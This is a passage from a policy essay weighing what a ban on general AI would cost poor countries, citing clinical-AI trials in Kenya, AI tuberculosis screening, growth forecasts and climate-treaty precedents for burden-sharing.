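Some of the best evidence on language models in ordinary clinics comes from Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to read a red alert before they can continue.

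One officer, Vyonne Njeri, was about to treat a feverish baby for a cold when a yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says about half of the tool's advice is helpful.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of other patients, a difference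 that could be due to chance. Many of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda, which both had an interest in a good result.

A randomised trial followed in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who between them saw 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that didn't clear up. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the rest.

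After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23 percent, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Michigan Public misleadingly reports the 23 percent as a decrease in treatment failures, although the raw count of failures was slightly higher with the tool. Neither the estimate nor the raw count shows that patients did better with the tool.

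In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They rated about 4 percent of a sample of the tool's red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate. However, the tool made no clear difference to how often clinicians gave antibiotics to feverish patients or found high blood pressure or malnutrition.

Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says treatment failure is so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers' results make a large benefit unlikely, at least at Penda, but a small one is still possible. Rural public clinics might gain more, because Penda already audited its clinicians' work. An older system of simple decision trees and other improvements had raised the share of Penda's care that followed national guidelines from 40 percent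 to over 90 percent within a year, without any language model.

Better advice could still save lives where care is worse. Agweyu and colleagues cite research finding that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. The tool cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, although these figures leave out the cost of computers and electronic records.

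Results from other countries are less encouraging. In a Nigerian study that the World Bank describes, health workers liked a language model's feedback but couldn't reliably tell its good advice from its bad. In Rwanda, researchers tested whether models could decide on referrals from recorded consultations, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. The Bank concludes that language models in frontline care are "not yet a priority". It cites a review of nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health. Only 17 of them measured effects on patients, quality or cost in frontline care in places with few resources.

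### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

Older, narrower AI has a stronger record. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 per million in high-income countries, so software that reads scans can provide a service patients would otherwise go without. The World Bank reports that clinics in Bangladesh with AI screening for diabetic eye disease saw 39.5 percent more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients who got an AI reading of their eye scans were about 30 percent more likely to follow up on a referral than those who had to wait for a human reading.

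Tuberculosis is the most important case, because it kills more than a million people a year even though drugs can cure it. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that such software catches 86 to 91 percent of cases and can work without an internet connection. A positive reading still needs to be confirmed by a laboratory test.

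Catching more cases does not always improve patients' health. In *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,462 adults at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus an X-ray read by AI.

| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and AI X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
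| People assigned | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started tuberculosis treatment within 56 days | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median wait for treatment | 11 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| Known deaths | 3 | 3 | 4 |

People in the X-ray group started treatment significantly faster than people in usual care. They also differed from people who got only HIV testing, which is the comparison that isolates the X-ray's effect, but that difference could have been due to chance. Too few people died to show whether the X-ray affected deaths. Compared with usual care, HIV testing plus the X-ray cost about $4,600 for each extra year of healthy life, in a country with an income of around $400 per person. However, the trial lasted only eight weeks and would have missed later benefits. The researchers used software from 2018, and newer versions are more accurate.

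Even perfect software would not make tuberculosis screening cheap. *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening* (Harkare, Verjans and colleagues, 2026) reports the costs of a campaign that X-rayed 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa. The campaign found 72 cases at $5,454 each. Screening cost about $20 per person, including 80 cents for the AI X-ray. The biggest expense in South Africa was staff, and in Lesotho it was hiring vehicles to reach mountain villages. Both screening methods used AI, so the study can't show how many cases health workers would have found without it.

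About a quarter of the 10.7 million people who develop tuberculosis each year go undiagnosed or unreported. Finding all of these missed cases would cost roughly $15 billion a year at that campaign's cost per case. The true cost could be much higher or lower, but the estimate suggests that a lack of money limits the use of existing AI far more than a ban would.

Results also depend on local conditions. The World Bank describes an Indian government assessment in which software read X-rays more accurately and more cheaply than radiologists. In Nigeria, adding portable X-ray machines with AI to a check for symptoms found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly.

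### Better specialised AI

Specialised AI can also help scientists find new drugs and vaccines. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and malaria researchers at Oxford have used it to study a parasite protein they want to target with a vaccine. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a small neural network on about 2,300 molecules and used it to find halicin, an antibiotic that kills tuberculosis bacteria in the laboratory. Neither project needed general AI, though neither had produced an approved vaccine or drug by the end of 2025.

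AlphaFold took far less computation than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. But ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, training a larger successor would require the exception for medical technology. Whether a ban slowed specialised research would therefore depend on how readily officials granted exceptions.

The market may be a bigger obstacle. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) says that neglected tropical diseases cause about 12 percent of the world's disease burden but get less than 1 percent of research spending. It predicts that AI drug discovery will favour diseases with paying customers unless funders offer research grants or promise to buy successful products. One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs in 2025, rentosertib, is for a lung-scarring disease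 that mostly affects older people and has a large market in rich countries.

AI might still help by making research cheaper. If designing a candidate drug for sleeping sickness cost $1 million instead of $50 million, a charity could pay for it. The charity would still have to pay for the trials, which usually cost much more than the design.

### What general AI might add

The largest promised gains would come from AI that could run whole research programmes. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He imagined millions of copies of a system more capable than most Nobel laureates choosing questions, designing experiments and directing laboratories. He thought this could make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease. He was less confident that poor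 countries would share in the gains.

This claim has to be a guess, since it concerns systems that don't exist. It is a reasonable guess about discovery, because many great advances in biology came from a few skilled people who might have made them sooner with more help. But medicine also depends on steps that more intelligence can't speed up as much.

Designing a vaccine can take much less time than testing and manufacturing it. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took until December, which was extraordinarily fast. Scientists created RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine that the WHO recommended, in 1987. The recommendation came in 2021, after decades of trials, gaps in funding and a pilot programme in Malawi, Ghana and Kenya.

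Suppose a new drug takes five years to discover, seven to test, and eight more to reach Malawi. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls from 20 years to 15.5. Halving the time the drug takes to reach Malawi would save four years, which would help patients there nearly as much.

Tuberculosis vaccines are especially slow to test. A vaccine called M72 prevented about half of cases among infected adults in an earlier trial, and researchers began a final trial in 2024 with plans for up to 20,000 participants. They need so many because few people fall ill each year. If 3 in every 1,000 unprotected people fall ill in a year, a group of 10,000 will have only about 30 cases.

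Amodei replies that trials take so long because most drugs barely work. In the example above, a vaccine that prevented half of cases would leave 15 cases after a year in an equally large vaccinated group, compared with 30 in the unvaccinated group, which is fairly weak evidence that it works. A vaccine that prevented 95 percent would leave one or two, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If general AI could design much better vaccines, it would shorten trials as well as discovery. Researchers would still need time to look for rare or late side effects, and factories would still have to make the doses.

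Rethink Priorities adds that new diagnostics need trained workers, supply chains and working delivery systems, which AI is unlikely to replace fully. This makes quick gains less likely in countries with weak health systems. But some inventions depend less on the health system than others. A single injection that gave lifelong protection would be easier to deliver in rural Malawi than six months of tuberculosis pills.

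### How long poor countries have waited

Antiretroviral drugs are the best-known case of a treatment that reached poor countries late. From 1996, combinations of these drugs made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries, at a cost of over $10,000 per patient per year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 per patient per year, and large donor programmes began soon afterwards. Malawi started free national treatment in 2004, eight years after the combinations came into use in rich countries.

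Wide coverage took much longer. When MacPherson and colleagues ran their trial in Blantyre in 2018 and 2019, at least 95 percent of participants who said they had HIV were taking the drugs, but this was more than two decades after the treatment arrived in 1996. In the earlier example about unequal access, a wait of more than about 12.5 years gave a poor person more reason than a rich one to be cautious about general AI. Most Africans with HIV were still untreated 12.5 years after 1996.

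The first Covid-19 vaccines arrived much faster. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020 and Malawi in March 2021. But rich governments had already bought most of the early supply. India then stopped most exports that spring as its own epidemic grew, which cut off the main supplier of COVAX, the international scheme for sharing doses. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

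India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization in October 2020 to suspend patents on Covid-19 products. Its members agreed to a much narrower measure in June 2022, when vaccine doses were no longer scarce. Delivery also failed in some places. In May 2021, Malawi burned nearly 20,000 expired doses, many of which had arrived only weeks before they expired.

New drugs can reach poorer countries sooner when funders plan ahead. American regulators approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, in June 2025, and small shipments reached Zambia and Eswatini that November.

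These cases suggest that a new treatment that rich countries also want might take anywhere from a few months to eight years to first reach a poor country. Reaching most of the people who need it could take ten to twenty years. Three products are too few for a confident forecast, and cheap, simple treatments should reach people sooner.

Malaria is different because rich countries have little use for a vaccine against it. Children in Malawi got the RTS,S vaccine in 2019, before it was in routine use anywhere. Poor countries are mostly waiting for someone to pay for research on diseases like this, so AI could help them more by making discoveries cheaper than by making them faster.

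### Deaths from a ten-year delay

A rough estimate for tuberculosis shows what a ban might cost. Suppose general AI would lead to a new vaccine or drug, and a ban delays it by ten years. The number of extra deaths is

10 × yearly deaths × share the tool could prevent × share of people reached × share of the advance that needs general AI.

Harkare and colleagues cite the WHO's figure of 1.23 million deaths in 2024. The other numbers in the table are guesses, chosen to span what an optimist and a pessimist about general AI might believe. The last column starts from the middle case and changes one factor at a time.

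| | Low | Middle | High | Deaths if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths the tool could prevent | 30% | 50% | 80% | 590,000 to 1.6 million |
| Share of people it would reach | 20% | 40% | 70% | 490,000 to 1.7 million |
| Share of the advance that needs general AI | 10% | 40% | 80% | 250,000 to 2 million |
| **Deaths from a ten-year delay** | **74,000** | **980,000** | **5.5 million** | |

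The high estimate is about 75 times the low one. The share of the advance that needs general AI contributes most to the gap because it varies eightfold, while the share of people reached varies three and a half times and the share of deaths prevented less than three times. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what scientists with only specialised AI would have discovered in the same ten years. Trials can show how well a vaccine works, and health ministries know roughly how many people they reach.

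Slow delivery does not by itself reduce the total health gains lost to a delay. If a vaccine takes 15 years to reach most Malawians with or without a ban, then a ban that delays its invention by ten years also delays each stage of its delivery by ten years. The total depends on how many people the vaccine eventually reaches. Critics of a ban can therefore accept everything above about late access and still say that the delay would kill people.

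Late access does matter if deaths are falling for other reasons. If tuberculosis deaths drop by 3 percent a year and the new tool would have reached poor countries 20 years from now without a ban, the middle estimate falls by about half, to roughly 470,000. If deaths instead stayed level, a longer ban that delayed the tool by 30 years would triple every total in the table.

The estimate covers only tuberculosis, and it leaves out any lives a ban would save by preventing a catastrophe. A full count would include other diseases, such as malaria, cancer and heart disease. Tuberculosis may not be representative of these, because doctors can already cure it and many of its victims die because they lack a diagnosis or a steady supply of pills. The share of progress that needs general AI is probably higher for diseases that nobody yet knows how to cure, such as Alzheimer's. If M72 worked, that share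 would be even smaller for tuberculosis, because a vaccine designed without general AI would prevent many of the same deaths.

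## Economic growth and who would receive it

Most forecasts of what AI will do for poorer economies concern AI that exists now, which the main proposals for a ban would largely leave in use, so these forecasts are a poor guide to what poorer countries would lose under a ban. That loss depends on how large the further gains from general AI would be, and on whether people in countries such as Malawi would receive any of them.

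### Jobs that AI could change

The World Bank estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. It expects AI to make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries and 18.7 percent in rich ones. If these estimates are right, jobs in developing countries are almost as likely to benefit from AI as jobs in rich countries, and about a third as likely to be automated.

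The underlying method rates how much of each occupation's work generative AI could do, then counts how many people hold each kind of job. Few jobs in Malawi score highly because most Malawians farm, and a language model can't do physical farm work. The ratings don't account for robots or any future system that could run a farm by itself.

The balance between help and harm is less certain than such precise figures suggest. In *Unlocking the Potential*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) sort jobs differently and find that about 13 percent of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are at significant risk of replacement, while only about 10 percent are likely to benefit. Sub-Saharan Africa is poorer than most developing regions, so by the World Bank's reasoning it should have fewer jobs at risk than the average, not three times as many. Schindler and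 colleagues warn that the same job title can cover very different tasks in different countries, which is a problem for any estimate of this kind.

### Estimates of growth

The World Bank also says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided governments act quickly to improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. Its reasoning is that training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers can take generations, and AI could spread some of their expertise sooner.

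The World Bank's growth figures are much more modest. In the most optimistic scenario it reports, AI raises developing countries' potential growth from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year during the 2020s. At the higher rate, their economies would grow about as much in ten years as they would in twelve at the lower rate. Advanced economies' growth triples in the same scenario, from 1.2 to 3.6 percent. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their lead in growth rates would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Their populations also grow faster, so the gap in income per person would close even more slowly. In its June outlook, the World Bank (2026) calls its own scenario of AI-driven growth illustrative.

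The IMF study has the most detailed figures for Africa. For each sector, Schindler and colleagues multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the share of firms or workers using it and by the saving on each task. They weight the results by sector size and add them up. If, hypothetically, AI affected a fifth of an economy's work, a tenth of firms used it, and it made that work a tenth cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.2 percent.

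Their estimate for sub-Saharan Africa is also a 0.2 percent gain in productivity over ten years, if conditions stay as they are. With the investment that would follow, GDP rises by 0.4 percent. The often-quoted 4 percent comes from a scenario with much wider use of AI. In that scenario, adoption at the level of richer regions adds 0.8 percentage points to productivity, useful AI in agriculture adds another 0.8, and other sectors add 0.3. Productivity then rises by 2.1 percent and GDP by 4 percent, about as much as the region's economy has recently grown in a single year.

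Most of the difference between 0.4 and 4 percent comes from more people using AI, not from AI becoming more capable. Less than 10 percent of the region has adopted AI, by a measure based on Windows computers, and around half of its people lack reliable power. Africa could still get most of the 4 percent under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues if it solved those problems. Without solving them, it might not gain much from general AI either.

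*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses data on how people use AI to value the time it currently saves at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4 percent of GDP. A ban on general AI would not take these savings away. In developing economies, a small group of professionals accounts for most of the use, and countries where English isn't an official language have more trouble spreading it.

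None of these estimates compares how fast a poor country would grow with general AI and without it, which a government would need to know when deciding on a ban.

### Experiments with firms, farms and schools

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with small firms, which involved 640 business owners in Kenya. Some got a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing well gained more than 15 percent, while those that had been doing badly did about 8 to 10 percent worse. The World Bank says the stronger owners were better at choosing and applying the advice.

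If general AI worked the same way, it would widen gaps between shopkeepers in the same street as well as between countries. But a more capable system could learn enough about a struggling shop to stop giving it bad advice, which might prevent this. An older experiment in India supports both views. As the development blog Under Development recounts, free hands-on consulting slowly raised productivity in textile firms by 17 percent, but most firms never adopted the same freely available practices by themselves. Written advice was not enough without consultants who stayed and helped, and general AI might provide similar help cheaply.

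About a fifth of small firms in six developing countries, including Kenya, India and Nigeria, use chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States, according to the World Bank. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, and more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

Farming matters more for growth in Africa, since about half the workforce depends on it. Schindler and colleagues cite a study in which farmers who got AI advice by text message had 16.6 percent higher yields and 23 percent higher farm incomes than similar farmers who didn't. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning farmers at random, so the users may have been more ambitious to begin with. Randomised trials of farm advice in general are less encouraging. Under Development discusses a review that found farmers often learned new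 methods, but their yields and profits did not reliably rise, often because they lacked buyers for a bigger harvest or credit to buy supplies.

The results from schools look better. Besides the tutoring by text message in Ghana, a six-week programme in Nigerian secondary schools used a chatbot as a tutor. Pupils gained the equivalent of about two years of schooling, according to research that Schindler and colleagues cite. The comparison pupils got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional supervised study. Two years of schooling is also a smaller gain where schools teach little, and in sub-Saharan Africa 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. The effect is still large for six weeks, and a ban would probably leave the model they used available.

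### How growth elsewhere could reach poor countries

A country can gain from general AI without using much of it. If AI let Chinese factories make tractors at half the cost, a Malawian farmer could rent one for less. Chinese factories have already cut the price of solar panels, which many African households bought without any help from their governments. General AI might also invent things that rich countries want and poor ones can copy, such as better batteries or seeds that survive drought.

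Growth abroad also raises demand for what poor countries sell. Zambia would probably export more copper if the world built many more data centers and robots. Migrants could also send more money home. Remittances to low- and middle-income countries were roughly $685 billion in 2024, more than foreign aid and foreign direct investment combined. In Nepal they equal about a quarter of GDP. But many Nepali migrants work in the Gulf as construction workers and drivers. If robots took over those jobs, remittances would fall even as the Gulf states grew richer.

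New technology has reached poor countries faster each time. According to the World Bank, steam engines came into wide use in lower-income countries about 80 years after they did in high-income ones, electricity 40 years after, and computers and the internet 20. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, half of its traffic came from middle-income countries. But access alone may not be enough for a country to benefit economically. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) find that a country needs a minimum level of skills to catch up. For countries below that level, they recommend AI that makes technology cheaper to learn and use.

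### The low-wage export route

South Korea and China began to grow quickly by selling simple manufactured goods made by cheap labour. Bangladesh has done the same with clothes, while India and the Philippines have sold call-centre and office services. Much of this trade depends on foreign companies saving money by using low-paid workers, and AI could become cheaper than those workers.

The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* mentions estimates that automation could eliminate up to 60 percent of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. With 2030 so close, that now looks too high, but a slower decline would still be serious in a country with few other large exports. Services might not replace the lost factory jobs. In a 2025 report on digital technology, the World Bank warned of "premature deprofessionalization", in which countries stop adding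 good office jobs before they become rich. Most of the remaining work would then be in farming and low-skilled services.

The evidence so far on how AI affects jobs in poorer countries is mixed. One large freelance platform reported that outsourcing to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025, especially in work that AI does well. In India, generative AI reduced monthly job postings for the most exposed office work, and beginners lost the most. But the World Bank also cites studies finding that AI has no measurable effect on outsourcing, or could increase it by making foreign workers more productive. For example, a Filipino accountant who can do twice as much in an hour is better value for clients, as long as they still need an accountant.

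General AI would remove that condition, because by definition it could do nearly all mental work. A ban would therefore protect some export jobs, though companies could still replace call-centre staff with existing chatbots and tailors with specialised sewing machines. Malawi exports mostly tobacco and has few such jobs to lose now, but if general AI were built, it would lose the chance to develop them later as Bangladesh did.

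People who lose work this way will find it hard to get compensation. Germany can tax its residents who gain from AI and retrain those who lose work, but Bangladesh can't tax an American AI company's shareholders. The World Bank notes that no established global institution redistributes income between countries on a large scale.

### Whether AI is the next mobile phone

Optimists expect poor countries to leapfrog with AI as they did with phones, but the blogger behind Under Development thinks the comparison fails. A mobile phone needed only a mast and an occasional charge. To make money from AI, a firm needs steady power, computers, a good internet connection, local data and managers who can act on the results, and firms that lack one of these usually lack several. An entry-level device that can go online costs the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa about 99 percent of a month's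 income.

The blogger points out that electricity has been useful for 140 years and about 600 million people in the region still don't have it, so even very valuable AI might not persuade investors to pay for the missing power lines. Poor countries also have little to gain from faster office work, because they have few office jobs for AI to disrupt. Around 57 percent of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, compared with 3 percent in high-income ones.

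These points are strong for present AI but weaker for general AI, which might manage a fertiliser supplier or plan a village power grid where nobody is trained to do it. The blogger replies that if AI can work without people, it can work without local people too, and its owners will get the money. The United States and China own all fifty of the top-ranked models.

But profits are only part of what an invention is worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators in the second half of the twentieth century kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. AI companies might keep much more if few of them compete, but with more competition, a Malawian farmer could pay less for fertiliser because of an AI system owned in California.

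The blogger does not claim that AI will make poor countries poorer in absolute terms, so the leapfrog critique is a weak argument for a ban. If general AI would bring poor countries little, they would lose little from a ban but gain nothing economically either.

### A second Great Divergence

*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), a report from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), compares AI to the steam engine. In the nineteenth century, industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest in income and life expectancy, which historians call the Great Divergence. UNDP fears a repeat because countries are unequally prepared for AI. Fewer than one in five rural people in Asia and the Pacific can do a simple calculation in a spreadsheet. UNDP also expects the harm to fall on those least able to cope. In one sample, 4.7 percent of women's jobs were highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4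 percent of men's.

UNDP thinks governments can prevent a second divergence. It wants them to invest in digital skills while they introduce AI systems, to share computing power and data with their neighbours, and to choose tools that suit local conditions. It does not propose stopping AI.

The history also supports a ban less than it may seem to. Life expectancy was below 40 in most countries in 1800 and is now about 60 in Mali, partly because of medicines and methods that industrial countries developed. A worldwide ban on steam engines would have kept countries much more equal, but it would also have kept nearly everyone poor. But the Indian weavers who lost their trade to British mills died too early to benefit from later medical advances such as antibiotics.

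### Mali and the detachment window

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, concerns AI that could do nearly everything, including physical work by robots, so it bears more directly on a ban. According to the post, Britain was about five times as rich per person as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich today. The 1800 figure is rough, since UNDP writes that regions had almost no income gap then. The post predicts that Mali will fall behind again during a "detachment window", when rich economies have sped up and poor ones have not yet followed.

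The argument assumes only that AI accelerates growth in the leading countries and that the same acceleration reaches poor countries some years later. Faster growth then widens the income gap even if the delay stays the same. When the leader grows at 2 percent a year, its income is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.2, times that of a country ten years behind. At 18 percent a year, its income is 1.18¹⁰, or about 5.2, times as large.

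In the model behind this, an economy consists of tasks that either machines or people do. Output is

Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f),

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f rises, growth speeds up, because people can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. Coefficient Giving assumes that f takes 15 years to reach 100 percent in the leading countries and that growth then reaches 18 percent a year.

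Employers hand a task to a machine once the machine costs less than a worker, which happens later where wages are low. In the post's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. Using it to replace a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000 saves $15,000 a year, while using it to replace one in Lilongwe who costs $2,000 loses $48,000. If machines are ten times less competitive in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, they need a little over three halvings, or about ten years, to become as competitive in the poor country as they are in the rich one today.

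If AI spreads to the developing world after a delay, average income there after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Coefficient Giving values each year cut from the delay at $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's yearly output.

These figures compare late adoption of general AI with immediate adoption, so they don't measure damage that general AI would do to poor countries. In both cases, poor countries end up far richer than they are now. A ban would close the gap by eliminating the gains in both cases. The model therefore supports spreading AI faster, though Coefficient Giving ranks preventing an AI catastrophe as even more important.

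Sceptics doubt that growth will reach 18 percent. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of about 5 percent a year in 2050, even in a scenario of rapid AI progress. Coefficient Giving answers that those experts weren't assuming full automation. It concedes that the argument matters much less if robots stay clumsy and AI automates only mental work, because countries with many young workers could then specialise in physical work and sell the results.

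Others think the post is too pessimistic about trade, because fast growth in rich countries would increase their demand for imports, which could help Mali's economy grow too. Coefficient Giving expects this demand to benefit mainly minerals, energy and tourism, since automated factories in rich countries and China would outcompete Ethiopian clothing makers.

The most serious objection for poor countries comes from Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft. He notes that many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies, including electricity, so assuming a fixed delay may be too optimistic. The few that caught up mostly started by selling cheap labour, and AI could remove that option. Coefficient Giving agrees that poor countries might end up permanently less automated, and says that this would only strengthen its case for helping them catch up. But if Mali loses its chance to export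 and the boom never reaches it, Mali could be poorer with general AI than without it, which changes what the model implies about a ban.

### A growing income and a growing gap

An invented example shows how a country can gain from general AI and still fall further behind. Income per person starts at $40,000 in a rich country and $1,000 in a poor one, a ratio of 40 to 1. The table gives incomes after 15 years, without inflation.

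| | Yearly growth, rich | Yearly growth, poor | Rich income | Poor income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No general AI | 2% | 4% | $53,800 | $1,800 | 30 to 1 |
| General AI, poor country gains | 8% | 5% | $126,900 | $2,080 | 61 to 1 |
| General AI, poor country loses | 8% | 3% | $126,900 | $1,560 | 81 to 1 |

In the second row, general AI makes the poor country 15 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, but the gap between it and the rich country is twice as wide. The ban is unfair by an absolute standard, which measures how well off the poor are, because it costs a poor person $280 a year that she badly needs. The ban is fairer by a relative standard, which compares the poor with the rich, because it lets the poor country keep catching up.

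Prioritarians favor the absolute standard here because the size of the gap doesn't matter to them in itself. A well-known philosophical objection to caring only about the gap is that making rich people poorer would count as an improvement even if nobody else gained.

But a wide gap can do harm that income figures don't show. If the poor person spends 30 percent of her income on food and fuel, and demand from much richer countries pushes those prices up by half, her cost of living rises by 15 percent and her whole gain disappears. A government 61 times poorer than its trading partners may also get worse terms in negotiations and lose more of its doctors to foreign hospitals. So even someone who cares only about how well off poor people are has reason to worry about the gap.

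In the third row, the two standards agree. Automation closes the poor country's clothing factories and call centres, and growth falls from 4 to 3 percent a year. After 15 years its people are 13 percent poorer than they would have been under a ban, and the gap has also widened. Someone who only added up incomes might still prefer general AI, because each rich person gains $73,000 and each poor person loses about $240. Anyone who thinks gains for the rich cannot justify making the poor poorer would prefer the ban.

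The loss could also be temporary. Suppose growth in the poor country falls to 3 percent for ten years while its export industries shrink, then jumps to 10 percent when cheap robots arrive. After ten years its people are 9 percent poorer than they would have been under a ban, but during the twelfth year they become richer. Young people would gain from general AI in this case, but a garment worker who was 60 when her factory closed might not live to see the recovery.

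## Climate agreements as a model for sharing the burden of restraint

Poor countries have had a similar argument before, about coal, oil and gas. Rich countries grew rich by burning these fuels. Scientists then found that the emissions were heating the planet, and in the late 1980s diplomats began asking every country to burn less. India and other developing countries objected that they would have to stay poor to solve a problem they had hardly caused. Governments responded with treaties in which every country shares the duty, but rich countries move first and help to pay. This approach worked very well for the ozone layer and much less well for the climate, and only part of it could work for a ban on general AI.

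### The right to development

In December 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and eight countries abstaining. Under the declaration, every person and all peoples have a human right to take part in and enjoy development, and states have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. The declaration is not legally binding, but governments have often reaffirmed it.

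Malawi's government could invoke the right to development against a ban that delayed new medicines, but that right doesn't cover every means of development. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that countries must exercise it in a way that also meets the needs of future generations.

Article 7 of the 1986 declaration gives some support to a ban. Under it, states should disarm and use the savings for development, especially in developing countries. By analogy, countries that stopped racing to build general AI could spend the savings on clinics and power lines. But weapons programmes spend public money, whereas most of the money for general AI belongs to companies, which could return it to their shareholders.

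### Who had to cut emissions

The UN climate convention of 1992 made "common but differentiated responsibilities" a principle of climate law. Under it, developed countries should take the lead, and the richest of them must pay the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur. The parties also recognised that how much poor countries do will depend on whether rich countries provide the promised money and technology.

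The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle strictly. It set binding emissions targets for developed countries, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, and none for developing countries, including China and India. Earlier in 1997, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. The countries with targets met them as a group, helped by the collapse of Soviet industry, but global emissions kept rising.

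Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target. Developed countries still have to provide money, while others may choose to. Nearly all governments joined, partly because each could decide how much to do, a choice that an AI ban couldn't offer them.

The climate convention also shows how a treaty's fixed list of rich countries can become outdated. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, still counts South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and China as developing in *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024*. Western governments now want China and Saudi Arabia to contribute too, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). If negotiators copied the climate lists into an AI treaty, China could claim compensation for a ban that its own companies helped make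 necessary.

### Necessities and luxuries

The philosopher Henry Shue gave a moral argument for treating countries differently in his 1993 essay *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*. A poor farmer may be unable to reduce the methane from her rice paddy without growing less food, whereas a rich commuter could reduce his emissions by driving a smaller car. Shue argued that it is unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries, even if cutting the farmer's emissions would cost less per tonne. In another essay, he compared cutting luxury emissions first to pawning jewellery before selling blankets in an emergency.

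Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi had drawn a similar distinction in 1991, between the survival emissions of the poor and the luxury emissions of the rich. The distinction applies to people rather than countries, so a banker in Mumbai may have luxury emissions while a pensioner heating one room in Detroit may have none.

### Sharing the bill by income

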